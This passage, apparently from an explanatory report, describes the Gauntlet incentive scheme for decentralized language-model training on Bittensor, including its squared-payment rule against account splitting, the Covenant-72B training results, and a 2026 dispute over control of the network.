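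As a further defence, Gauntlet subtracts the lowest score from each account's score, squares the result and divides the round's payment in proportion. Lidin and colleagues want an owner with ten graphics processors to run one strong account instead of ten weak ones. Whether squaring achieves this depends on how quickly scores rise with computing power. Ignoring the subtraction, splitting one account into two equal ones is profitable if each scores more than about 71% of what the single account would have, since 2 × 0.71² is just over 1. Ratings based on rankings may not double when computing power does. If they do, merging accounts earns more, as it does with the squared payment for contest steps.

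The 1.2-billion-parameter model performed about as well on three standard tests as one trained conventionally for the same number of steps. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) then used Gauntlet to train a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens of text. It scored 67.1 on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, against 65.6 for Meta's older LLaMA-2-70B. In this version, accounts' portions of text may overlap, and an account receives a negative score if its update helps more on random text than on its own portion. The payments attracted enough useful work to train working models, but we can't tell from these results how many accounts shared an owner.

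Participants also depend on whoever runs the network. Covenant AI, the company behind the larger model, left Bittensor in April 2026. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reported that Covenant's founder accused Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves, one of the 2025 paper's six authors, of keeping control of the network and suspending payments to Covenant's part of it. The next day, The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) reported Steeves's reply that he has no power to suspend the payments.
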